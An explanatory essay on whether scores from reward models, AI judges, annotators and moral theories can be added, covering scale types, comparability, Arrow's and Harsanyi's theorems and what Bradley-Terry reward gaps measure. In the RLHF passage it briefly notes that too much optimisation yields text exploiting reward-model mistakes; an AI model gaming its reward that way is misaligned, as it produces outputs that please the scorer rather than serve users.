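# The hidden assumption of comparable scales across reward models, judges and moral theories

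## What a score means and when scores can be added

When developers train or test an AI system, they rarely rely on a single source of judgment to tell better outputs from worse ones. They hire many human annotators, train several reward models (networks that give a number to a prompt and a response), or ask several language models to act as judges. Philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is correct face a similar task when they weigh one theory's recommendations against another's. An *evaluator* here is anything that scores or ranks options, whether a person, a model or a moral theory. People usually combine evaluators by adding their scores, averaging them or taking the lowest. Each operation rests on an assumption about how one evaluator's numbers relate to another's, and the people who use it seldom state that assumption.

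Suppose three evaluators score two responses, A and B, to the same question. The first gives A a 6 and B a 5, the second gives them 7 and 6, and the third gives them 2 and 5. The totals are 15 for A and 16 for B, so B wins. If we divide the third evaluator's scores by three, that evaluator still ranks B above A, and the other scores haven't changed. But the totals are now 13⅔ for A and 12⅔ for B, so A wins.

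Whether the division did any harm depends on what the scores meant, which we can't determine from the six numbers alone. If the third evaluator's gap of three points represented a difference three times as large as the others' gaps of one point, the division discarded that information and the original total was right. If the third evaluator merely spreads its scores more widely, the original total gave it extra influence for no good reason.

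### Kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for such questions comes from psychology. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. In the end, its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by how one can transform their numbers without making them less useful.

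On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so one can replace every number x with f(x), for any increasing function f. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences, so one can replace x only with ax + b, where a is positive. This changes the unit and moves the zero, as in converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit or dates from one calendar to another. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so only the unit can change and one can replace x only with ax. Economists call a score cardinal when it lies on at least an interval scale.

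Averages need an interval scale. The item in the middle of a ranking stays there under any change that preserves order, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can move an item that was at the mean away from it. Stevens saw little point in forbidding psychologists to average ordinal data, which they did all the time, often with useful results. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

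Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a five-point rubric for people rating AI outputs, in which 5 is correct, clear and notably helpful, 4 is correct, clear and useful, and 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. Adding these ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, but nothing in the rubric makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for a response, rejects such scales for a different reason, that a 1 is not five times less good than a 5. This is true but less serious, because scores can be added or averaged without meaningful ratios. Temperatures in Celsius can be averaged, for example, even though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

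A scale's type also depends on what it is meant to measure. *The problem of scale*, a chapter on psychological measurement, classifies the Beaufort scale as an interval scale of wind speed but only an ordinal scale of the wind's effects. Similarly, a reward model's score could be cardinal as a measure of how often people choose a response but only ordinal as a measure of how good the response is.

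Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned Stevens's idea into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every transformation that the scale allows. If yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, today's reading is 1.10 times yesterday's. In centigrade the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so the claim about the ratio is not meaningful. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and centigrade.

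The test applies to whole statements, so it neither permits nor forbids an operation such as addition in general. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February, even though computing a mean involves adding. It is not meaningful to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third. Suppes and Zinnes also discuss the schoolroom rule against adding weight to height. The claim that weight plus height is the same constant for everyone in a group can be true in pounds and inches but false in kilograms and inches. If the units were fixed and only the zero points could change, the claim would stay true, because moving a zero only changes the constant. Whether such a claim is meaningful therefore depends on which changes of unit and zero point each scale allows, not on the physical difference between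 weight and height.

Adding two evaluators' scores raises the same problem as adding weight to height. If the three evaluators in the example give ordinal scores, the claim that B has the higher total fails the test, but the claim that two of the three rank A above B passes it.

### Units and levels

Giving each evaluator a better scale would not be enough to make the total meaningful. Dividing by three only changes the unit, which an interval scale permits, so the reversal can happen even when each evaluator's own differences are meaningful. We can know that the third evaluator's gap of 3 is half the size of its gap of 6 between two other responses without knowing whether that gap of 3 is larger than the first evaluator's gap of 1. People often confuse comparing differences within one evaluator with comparing them across evaluators. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational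 Basis Approach*, separates the two for the case economists study, where the evaluators are people and the scores are their utilities. Cardinality concerns differences within one person's utilities, while comparability concerns comparisons between people and comes in more than one form.

*Unit comparability* is the assumption that a difference of one point means the same for two evaluators. Sums and averages need this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it by the changes it allows: everyone's scores may be multiplied by one common number a, and a private constant bᵢ may be added to each evaluator i's scores. If sᵢ(A) is evaluator i's score for A, then A's total minus B's is the sum of the terms sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B). The private constants cancel in each term and the common multiplier scales all the terms equally, so the winner stays the same. If each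 evaluator has a private multiplier aᵢ instead, the difference becomes the sum of aᵢ[sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B)], which can change sign. In the example, it equals a₁ + a₂ − 3a₃, so if the first two multipliers are 1, A wins whenever the third is below two thirds.

That threshold is useful because someone who cannot defend an exact exchange rate between evaluators may still be able to defend a range, and B wins at any rate above two thirds. Normalisation rescales each evaluator's scores to a common range or spread, which sets the multipliers by convention.

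*Level comparability* is the assumption that a given score marks the same absolute level for two evaluators. It allows any increasing transformation, however uneven, provided everyone's scores undergo the same one. A rule that takes the minimum needs this assumption, but it doesn't need differences between scores to mean anything, because the lowest score stays lowest under any such transformation. If two annotators read the five-point rubric alike, a 4 from one marks a better response than a 3 from the other, so taking the minimum makes sense even if the rubric's steps are unequal.

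Some changes to the scores in the example show how the two rules come apart:

| Change | Totals (A, B) | Winner by total | Lowest scores (A, B) | Winner by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 16 | B | 2, 5 | B |
| Divide the third evaluator's scores by three | 13⅔, 12⅔ | A | ⅔, 1⅔ | B |
| Multiply the third evaluator's scores by four | 21, 31 | B | 6, 5 | A |
| Add ten to the third evaluator's scores | 25, 26 | B | 6, 5 | A |
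| Square every score | 89, 86 | A | 4, 25 | B |

Adding ten to one evaluator's scores doesn't affect which option has the higher total, but it can change which has the higher minimum. Squaring every evaluator's scores preserves their order if they are all positive, so it can change the comparison of totals but not the comparison of minimums. Multiplying one evaluator's scores by a constant can change either comparison, depending on the constant. A developer who distrusts the average and switches to the minimum is therefore replacing one assumption with another. The new assumption may be harder to defend, because two evaluators could easily agree on how much an improvement is worth while starting from different zeros.

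A rule that mixes the average with the minimum needs scores whose units and levels are both comparable across evaluators. Its ranking is then sure to survive a rescaling only if every evaluator's scores undergo the same change ax + b, with a positive. Counting how many evaluators put a response below zero requires only that zero mean the same thing for all of them. If scores are not comparable at all, Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen proved that no rule can satisfy a short list of mild conditions.

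We may not know how two evaluators' units compare either because there is no fact about how they compare or because nobody has measured it. The formal conditions are the same in both cases, and Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes them as ways of making certain types of information inadmissible. Roberts argues that the reason still matters, because one can try to estimate a comparison that is meaningful but unavailable.

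*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through a case of the unmeasured kind. A power grid cannot accept all the power that solar panel owners could generate, so the operator must decide whose output to cut. Each owner's loss is the energy cut, multiplied by a personal factor for how much a unit of lost output hurts. If the operator knows the factors, it can add up the losses and minimise the total. If it can tell only who is worse off than whom, it can protect the worst-off owner. If the factors differ and the operator does not know them, it has no justification for adding up the losses. Hall and colleagues then recommend maximising the product of the owners' gains relative to a complete shutdown, because changing one owner's unit multiplies the product for every option by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. They also ask designers to write the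 comparability assumption into the specification, where others can dispute it.

### Where alignment methods combine scores

Many of these scores come from preference training, best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a product. As Lambert describes it, the process starts with a model that can already answer questions. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual fitting method, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Too much of this adjustment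 produces text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the language model before this stage. They maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so the size of the reward unit matters even with a single reward model.

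Alignment work brings together scores or judgments from different sources at four places. The least visible is reward model fitting, where nobody writes down a sum over annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers draw comparisons from a population of annotators and fit one scalar reward to all the comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says this procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The paper mainly questions whether annotators hold stable preferences at all. But even if they do, a choice between two responses does not show how strongly the annotator preferred one. Some early projects recorded strength of preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced each answer to a win or loss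 before training.

Developers also combine reward models. They may train one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and add the two scores with weights, or train several for the same purpose and take the average or the minimum. Each model has its own arbitrary zero, which doesn't affect how a sum or average ranks responses but can change which score is the minimum, unless the zeros are aligned in some other way.

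Scores from several language-model judges are often explicitly added together to reduce the biases of single judges, which favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or their own output. *AGORA* (2026) avoids assuming that a 4 from one judge equals a 4 from another. It estimates one hidden quality for each item, and thresholds for each judge that capture how that judge uses the rating scale. To put the scores on a common measure, it instead assumes that all the judges measure the same quality. This seems reasonable for factual accuracy but is harder to accept where judges apply different criteria for a good answer.

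Moral theories are the fourth case. Someone who is unsure which theory is right can take the choice-worthiness each theory assigns to an option (how strongly the theory recommends it), multiply it by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. But weighting by probability does not put the theories' scores in a common unit. If one theory counts only welfare and another forbids breaking promises, adding their scores requires knowing how much welfare a broken promise is worth, and neither theory contains an answer. More data might reveal how two annotators' scales compare, but it is unclear what data could do this for two moral theories.

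## What social choice theory proves about comparable scores

Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. He was asking how a society could rank its options if all it knew was how each member ranked them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, he left out strength of preference on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so measuring the strength of people's preferences would not help. If we treat the members as evaluators, Arrow's five conditions on a rule for combining their rankings are:

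- The rule works for every combination of rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so three evaluators can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If every evaluator strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y.
- No evaluator is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
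- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each evaluator ranks x against y, and not on where they place other options. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If three evaluators rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

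Arrow called the conditions value judgments, and one can reject any of them. He defended the first by arguing that people choose a rule before they know what everyone prefers. The same is true of a developer who decides how to combine reward models before seeing their scores. The independence condition is more controversial. Borda scoring and rescaling to a common range both violate it, because a third option can change the points or the range that determine how x compares with y.

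### Cardinal scores without a common scale

In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to cardinal scores, which contain more information. He showed that Arrow's conditions remain incompatible as long as nothing connects one evaluator's scale to another's.

The reason, according to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, is that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three measurements, and independence leaves only two per evaluator. In the earlier example, the third evaluator gives A a 2 and B a 5. By changing the unit and the zero, we can turn these scores into 1 and 2, 0 and 1,000, or any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that treats all these pairs as equivalent can use only their order, not the size of the gap. If the evaluator gave a third option, C, a 3, we could say that B's lead over A is three times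 C's lead over A, whatever the unit. But independence forbids using C to compare A with B.

*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives a proof that a rule must make one evaluator a dictator if it satisfies Arrow's other conditions and ignores each evaluator's choice of zero and unit. Arrow's other conditions and ignoring the choice of zero together imply that there is a set of weights, none of them negative, such that the option with the higher weighted sum always wins. Suppose two evaluators have positive weights and disagree about x and y, and the weighted sum favours x. If we multiply the scores of the evaluator who prefers y by a large enough number, the sum favours y instead. But this only changes that evaluator's unit, so the result should have stayed the same. A single evaluator must therefore have all the weight. No rule can meet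 these conditions and also treat evaluators alike.

A shared zero point without a shared unit doesn't help if the zero is arbitrary. We could move everyone's zero by the same amount and then rescale each evaluator's scores around the new zero, which would shift each evaluator's scores by a different amount. Counting the evaluators who score a response below zero works only if zero has a fixed meaning, such as the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

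### What each assumption permits

The table shows which rules become available as evaluators' scores become more comparable. Some of the underlying results also assume that tiny changes in scores never cause a jump in the overall ranking.

| What evaluators share | Changes that preserve the information | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and zero for each evaluator | One evaluator decides |
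| A fixed zero | A separate increasing transformation for each evaluator that keeps zero in place | Counting evaluators below zero, for example |
| Units | One unit for all, a separate zero for each | Weighted sums, or the plain sum if evaluators count equally |
| Levels | One increasing transformation for all | The lowest, median or highest score; leximin |
| Units and levels | One unit and one zero for all | The average, adjusted for inequality between scores |
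| Units, levels and a fixed zero | One unit for all, with zero fixed | Also sums that give extra weight to low scores, such as sums of square roots |

Under unit comparability, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the plain sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, treats evaluators alike and ranks x above y whenever some evaluator prefers x and none prefers y. They adapted the proof from the mathematician John Milnor. For example, the three evaluators gave A scores of 6, 7 and 2, for a total of 15. Suppose another option, D, gets a 5 from each of them, which also totals 15. Because the evaluators count equally, we can put each option's scores in increasing order, giving 2, 6, 7 and 5, 5, 5. Because each evaluator's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract the smaller number from both options at each position, leaving 0, 1, 2 and 3, 0, 0. Sorting and subtracting again gives 0, 1,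 0 and 0, 0, 1, which are identical once sorted. The rule must therefore rank A and D equally. The same procedure works for any two options with equal totals, and it follows that an option with a higher total must win.

If evaluators need not count equally, weighted sums are also possible. Unequal weights are a natural choice when combining a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness, or when combining moral theories that seem unequally likely to be true. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

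Level comparability permits rules that rank options by the score at one position, such as the minimum, median or maximum. In the example, B has the higher minimum (5 against 2), but A has the higher median (6 against 5) and maximum (7 against 6). Taking the median of several judges' scores therefore requires their levels to be comparable, but not their units. Hall and colleagues note that choosing the minimum from among these rules requires a further equity condition, such as that a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off never makes things worse if it leaves their order unchanged.

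Leximin refines the minimum by breaking ties with the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. Building on work by the economist Peter Hammond, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived it from level comparability and the same three conditions they used for the sum, plus two more. The two extra conditions are that evaluators who are indifferent between all the options have no influence, and that the rule is not the mirror image of leximin, which always favours the highest scores. If two evaluators disagree and all the others are indifferent, leximin always sides with the one whose scores are lower under both options, however little it gains and however much the other loses. The rule cannot make an exception for very large losses because level comparability does not allow the sizes of gains and losses to be compared.

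The sum also satisfies the two extra conditions, so the two rules differ only in what they assume about comparability. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once any comparison between people was possible, leximin needed no less information than the sum, even though it seems to need less and might therefore appeal to someone who can't compare units.

It is also unclear how far a comparability assumption can justify a moral conclusion. The sum ignores how scores are distributed, but with only unit comparability we can't ask who is worse off anyway. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, called this starting point "somewhat arbitrary" and derived a similar result with both levels and units comparable. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full comparability leaves both leximin and the sum (up to how ties are broken), even if we require equal treatment, a minimal form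 of equity and no influence for indifferent evaluators. A developer who adds reward-model scores because their zeros are arbitrary has a good reason not to compare levels, but no reason to think that a very low score from one model is unimportant.

These theorems take the comparison between evaluators as given. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a preparatory stage in which an observer chooses scores that are already comparable, and they acknowledge that thoughtful observers can disagree completely about this choice. The theory can do little to settle these disagreements.

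### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, seemed to offer a way to derive a sum without assuming comparability. His theorem adds lotteries to the options, such as a coin toss between two outcomes, and has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. This means that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and their unit and zero are arbitrary.
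2. The overall ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking places them level.

By the third premise, the overall utility of a lottery depends only on the list of personal utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two utilities, and by the second premise its overall utility is the average of the two overall utilities. Other odds give averages weighted by those odds. Overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the personal utilities, plus a constant.

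The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose our three evaluators' scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. B wins with weights of 1, 1 and 1, but A wins with weights of 1, 1 and ⅓. Both rankings satisfy all three premises. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because we could divide the third evaluator's utilities by three and then give everyone a weight of 1. To choose the weights, we must already know how much one evaluator's point is worth compared with another's.

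Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, in a passage quoted by the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, who would rationally maximise average utility. But this observer must already be able to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another.

Sen questioned instead whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being at all, even for one person. Weymark, who had formalised this objection, traces it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal while utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. Suppose three outcomes give a cautious person well-being of 4, 16 and 36, and this person is indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The middle utility must then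 be halfway between the others, for example 2, 4 and 6, even though 16 is less than halfway from 4 to 36. If everyone is like this, adding their utilities means adding the square roots of their well-being, which favours the worse off and so isn't utilitarianism in the usual sense.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), Sen credited Harsanyi with a mathematical achievement but denied that his theorems were about utilitarianism proper. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this critique without examining it further, while those who relied on utilitarianism made little effort to answer it.

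In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) replies that words such as "well-being" don't refer to one precise quantity, or at least didn't when the debate began. If so, there is no independent fact about whether 16 is less than halfway from 4 to 36, and Harsanyi did as much as anyone could coherently ask. This seems to me the stronger position for someone who has no other way to measure well-being, but it only makes differences within one person's life meaningful and leaves the weights between people open.

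*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the goal of having reward models recover a population's average utility. Averaging requires a common unit of utility, which the theorem does not provide. The paper's model, in which each user's choices depend on a utility plus random noise, provides this unit by assuming that the noise has the same spread for everyone.

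### Looking for a common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to justify unit comparability instead of assuming it. They look for a common unit outside the evaluators. In their simplest example, people consume two goods in amounts x₁ and x₂, and person s has the utility vˢ(x₂) + x₁. Giving any person t more units of the first good raises that person's utility by t, whatever else they have, so this good can serve as the common unit.

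The unit can be any family of changes φₜ to the options, not just amounts of a physical good, as long as making a change of size t and then one of size t′ has the same effect as a single change of size t + t′. Such a family is a unit for a utility function u if u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t wherever the change is possible. Caradonna and Raines call a set of utilities comparable if one family is a unit for all of them. They prove that the plain sum is still the only permitted rule when the conditions d'Aspremont and Gevers used in 1977 are applied only to comparable sets.

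Under a mild regularity condition, utilities are comparable exactly when, at every option, some direction of change raises all of them at the same rate. For example, if one evaluator's scores are always twice another's, the two rank all options identically, but no change raises both scores equally, so the scores have no common unit.

The test is much weaker when evaluators score different features. Suppose responses vary in two features, x₁ and x₂, and the first evaluator's score is x₁ while the second's is x₂. Raising both features by one raises both scores by one, so the scores are comparable and their sum is x₁ + x₂. If we triple the second evaluator's scores, raising x₁ by one and x₂ by a third raises both scores by one, so the new scores are comparable too. But their sum is x₁ + 3x₂, which ranks many responses differently, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either sum.

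Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several units may be possible and that choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations. They trace the freedom in Harsanyi's weights to this choice of unit. A large and varied group leaves fewer possibilities. For expected-utility preferences, only weighted sums of expected utilities, the product rule associated with Nash bargaining, and combinations of the two remain.

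In their tax example, the choice reverses which of two tax changes does less harm. Both changes raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. If we add up a standard money-based measure of each household's welfare, the second change does less harm (a loss of 1.31 against 1.55). But these measures have no common unit, even though they all use the same reference prices. Their logarithms do have one, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, and if we add those up, the first change does less harm (0.65 against 0.88). The reversal depends on counting a 1% gain as equally valuable to richer and poorer households, which is a moral judgment.

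The approach also requires utilities to vary smoothly over a continuous space and have no peak within it. A finite list of responses doesn't provide such a space, although lotteries over the responses can. At every point, there must also be some change that everyone prefers. This fails when people divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, because any gain for one is a loss for another. But the condition applies to the whole space, so people may still face conflicts within the smaller set of feasible options. Even when a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as if they shared it, not that it captures what people actually feel.

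Another possible unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that if people can't detect very small changes, their utility functions are almost unique, and that these thresholds can make comparisons between people meaningful. The paper argues only that we can't dismiss weighted sums as meaningless, not that we should use the thresholds this way. If we did, evaluators who notice finer differences would have more influence, because they would count more steps between the same two options.

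## What a Bradley-Terry reward measures

Most reward models already use a unit of this kind, because their scores measure how reliably people choose one response over another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the model behind these scores to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate players' strengths from game results, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

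For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of someone choosing y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r is the reward, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

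*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward, and train the whole network to minimise a loss over pairs of responses. If an annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss for that pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response is one point ahead, and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

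### Where the unit comes from

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model is to suppose that an annotator's impression of a response equals its quality plus random noise, and that the annotator chooses the response that makes the better impression. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale b, the chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ is σ((u₁ − u₂)/b), where u₁ and u₂ are their qualities. Because choices depend only on this ratio, the model sets b to 1, which makes the noise scale the unit of reward. The reward is therefore β times the quality, where β = 1/b is the sharpness of the choices. If annotators became twice as consistent, halving b, every reward gap would double even though the responses hadn't changed.

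*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula from noise that varies between annotators instead of between occasions. A gap between two rewards then measures how widely people agree on which response is better, but under either derivation it doesn't measure how much the difference between the responses matters.

Suppose annotators compare an answer with a copy that contains a spelling error, and reject the copy 99% of the time. They also compare safe medical advice with advice that could kill someone, and reject the dangerous advice 99% of the time. The reward gap is log 99, or about 4.6, in both cases. The gap would be larger for the spelling error, 6.9 compared with 2.9, if annotators rejected the misspelled copy 99.9% of the time but the dangerous advice only 95% of the time, because it takes medical knowledge to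 notice the danger.

The relative sizes of gaps also depend on the shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues note that Gaussian noise leads to a similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, but it assigns different gaps to the same choices. Mistakes in the labels distort the gaps as well. The last column of this table shows what happens to the Bradley-Terry gap if we reverse 30% of the labels at random:

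| How often people choose the better response | Bradley-Terry gap | Gap with Gaussian noise | Bradley-Terry gap with 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.09 | 0.85 |

The gap in the bottom row is 6.9 times the gap in the top row under the Bradley-Terry model, 5.0 times with Gaussian noise, and 2.3 times with the faulty labels. A reward is therefore a cardinal measure of quality only if the noise has the assumed shape and the same scale for every comparison.

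### Prompts without a common zero

Let C(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. If we add it to every reward, the gap in the loss becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so the loss doesn't change. We could add ten points to every answer to a maths question and take ten points from every poem, and the reward model would fit its training data exactly as well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) removes this freedom with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, because stray offsets make the minimum or median of several reward models meaningless. But the penalty only imposes a convention. It pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, even if both responses are excellent.

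Comparisons fix scores up to a single constant when they link all the responses, directly or through a chain of other responses. Annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt's scores can shift by their own constant without changing the predicted preferences. A trained network still gives definite scores to responses to different prompts, but how those scores compare depends on how the network generalises, not on anyone's choices.

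This makes it hard to use a reward as an absolute standard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that developers can't easily set a trusted threshold for a good enough response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that converts rewards into probabilities for such uses. But if the offsets differ between prompts, no single conversion can be right for all prompts.

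Rescaling the scores within each prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) fitted Bradley-Terry scores to a language model's choices between documents that answered the same query, then compared the scores with human grades across queries. Standardising the scores within each query did not produce a shared scale. Calibrating them with a grading rubric, which adds information about absolute quality, raised their correlation with the human grades in every set of queries.

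The spread of rewards differs between prompts too. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model for helpfulness, and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. The relationship varied from prompt to prompt, so the same gap in reward could separate many responses on one prompt and few on another. The paper uses "miscalibration" for this mismatch between rewards and ranks, and a reward that predicted human choices perfectly could still be miscalibrated in this sense.

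Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare responses only within a prompt. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, comparisons across prompts produce more accurate labels, because the two responses tend to differ more in quality. Such comparisons would also determine the prompts' offsets relative to one another. But annotators would have to decide whether a decent poem is a better response than a good proof, and if they favoured whichever subject interested them more, the offsets would include that preference.

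### One label per pair

The derivation treats a gap as a summary of how often people choose each response, but annotators usually label a pair only once. One label can't show whether people would split 60 to 40 or all agree. The loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, so if a reward model could fit each pair separately, training would push every gap towards infinity.

Gaps stay finite because the network uses the same parameters for many pairs, and because developers eventually stop training. If 100 similar pairs each have one label and annotators chose the longer response in 73 of them, a network that can't tell the pairs apart will learn a gap of about 1 between the longer and shorter responses. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on which pairs the network treats as similar.

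Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. It collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A reward model's training data may contain N responses but only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues still prove that a neural network's reward gaps converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

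Even then, large gaps are hard to estimate. The error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of choosing the better response. This factor is 4 for an even split and about 1,000 when p is 99.9%. When annotators are nearly unanimous, as they often are about the worst responses, a small error in the predicted probability therefore becomes a large error in the estimated gap.

### Whether order is enough

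Sun and colleagues argue that the size of a gap doesn't matter. In their view, a reward model only has to identify good responses, so it needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward would. As a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. The classifier's raw output serves as the reward, though the gaps no longer have the Bradley-Terry meaning.

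The reply is correct for best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The system makes the same choice whether three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 50, and adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the choice either. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings like this one.

Training with a KL penalty is different. For each prompt, the policy that maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence is

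π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset C(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same amount, so it cancels. The gaps remain. The odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/λ), and doubling the gap squares this factor. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response and λ is ½, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 7 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives odds of about 55 to 1.

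When λ is 1 and the reference policy gives the responses equal probability, the trained model produces each response as often as annotators would choose it. In the earlier example, it would give the fatal medical advice instead of the safe advice one time in 20, and the misspelt answer instead of the correct one one time in 1,000. A smaller λ would make both mistakes rarer, but the fatal one would still be more common. Developers can compensate for a uniform change in the unit by adjusting λ, but no single λ can undo an uneven change such as the one in the last column of the table.

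How much better one outcome is than another also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The order of the three outcomes isn't enough to determine which action is better.

### Reward margins and human choices

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the two rewards differ by 1. We can test whether rewards are calibrated in this sense. With one label per pair, a test has to pool many pairs with similar predictions, and a model can pass it while being wrong about each of them. If people were unanimous about half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, a model that predicted 75% for every pair would look perfectly calibrated.

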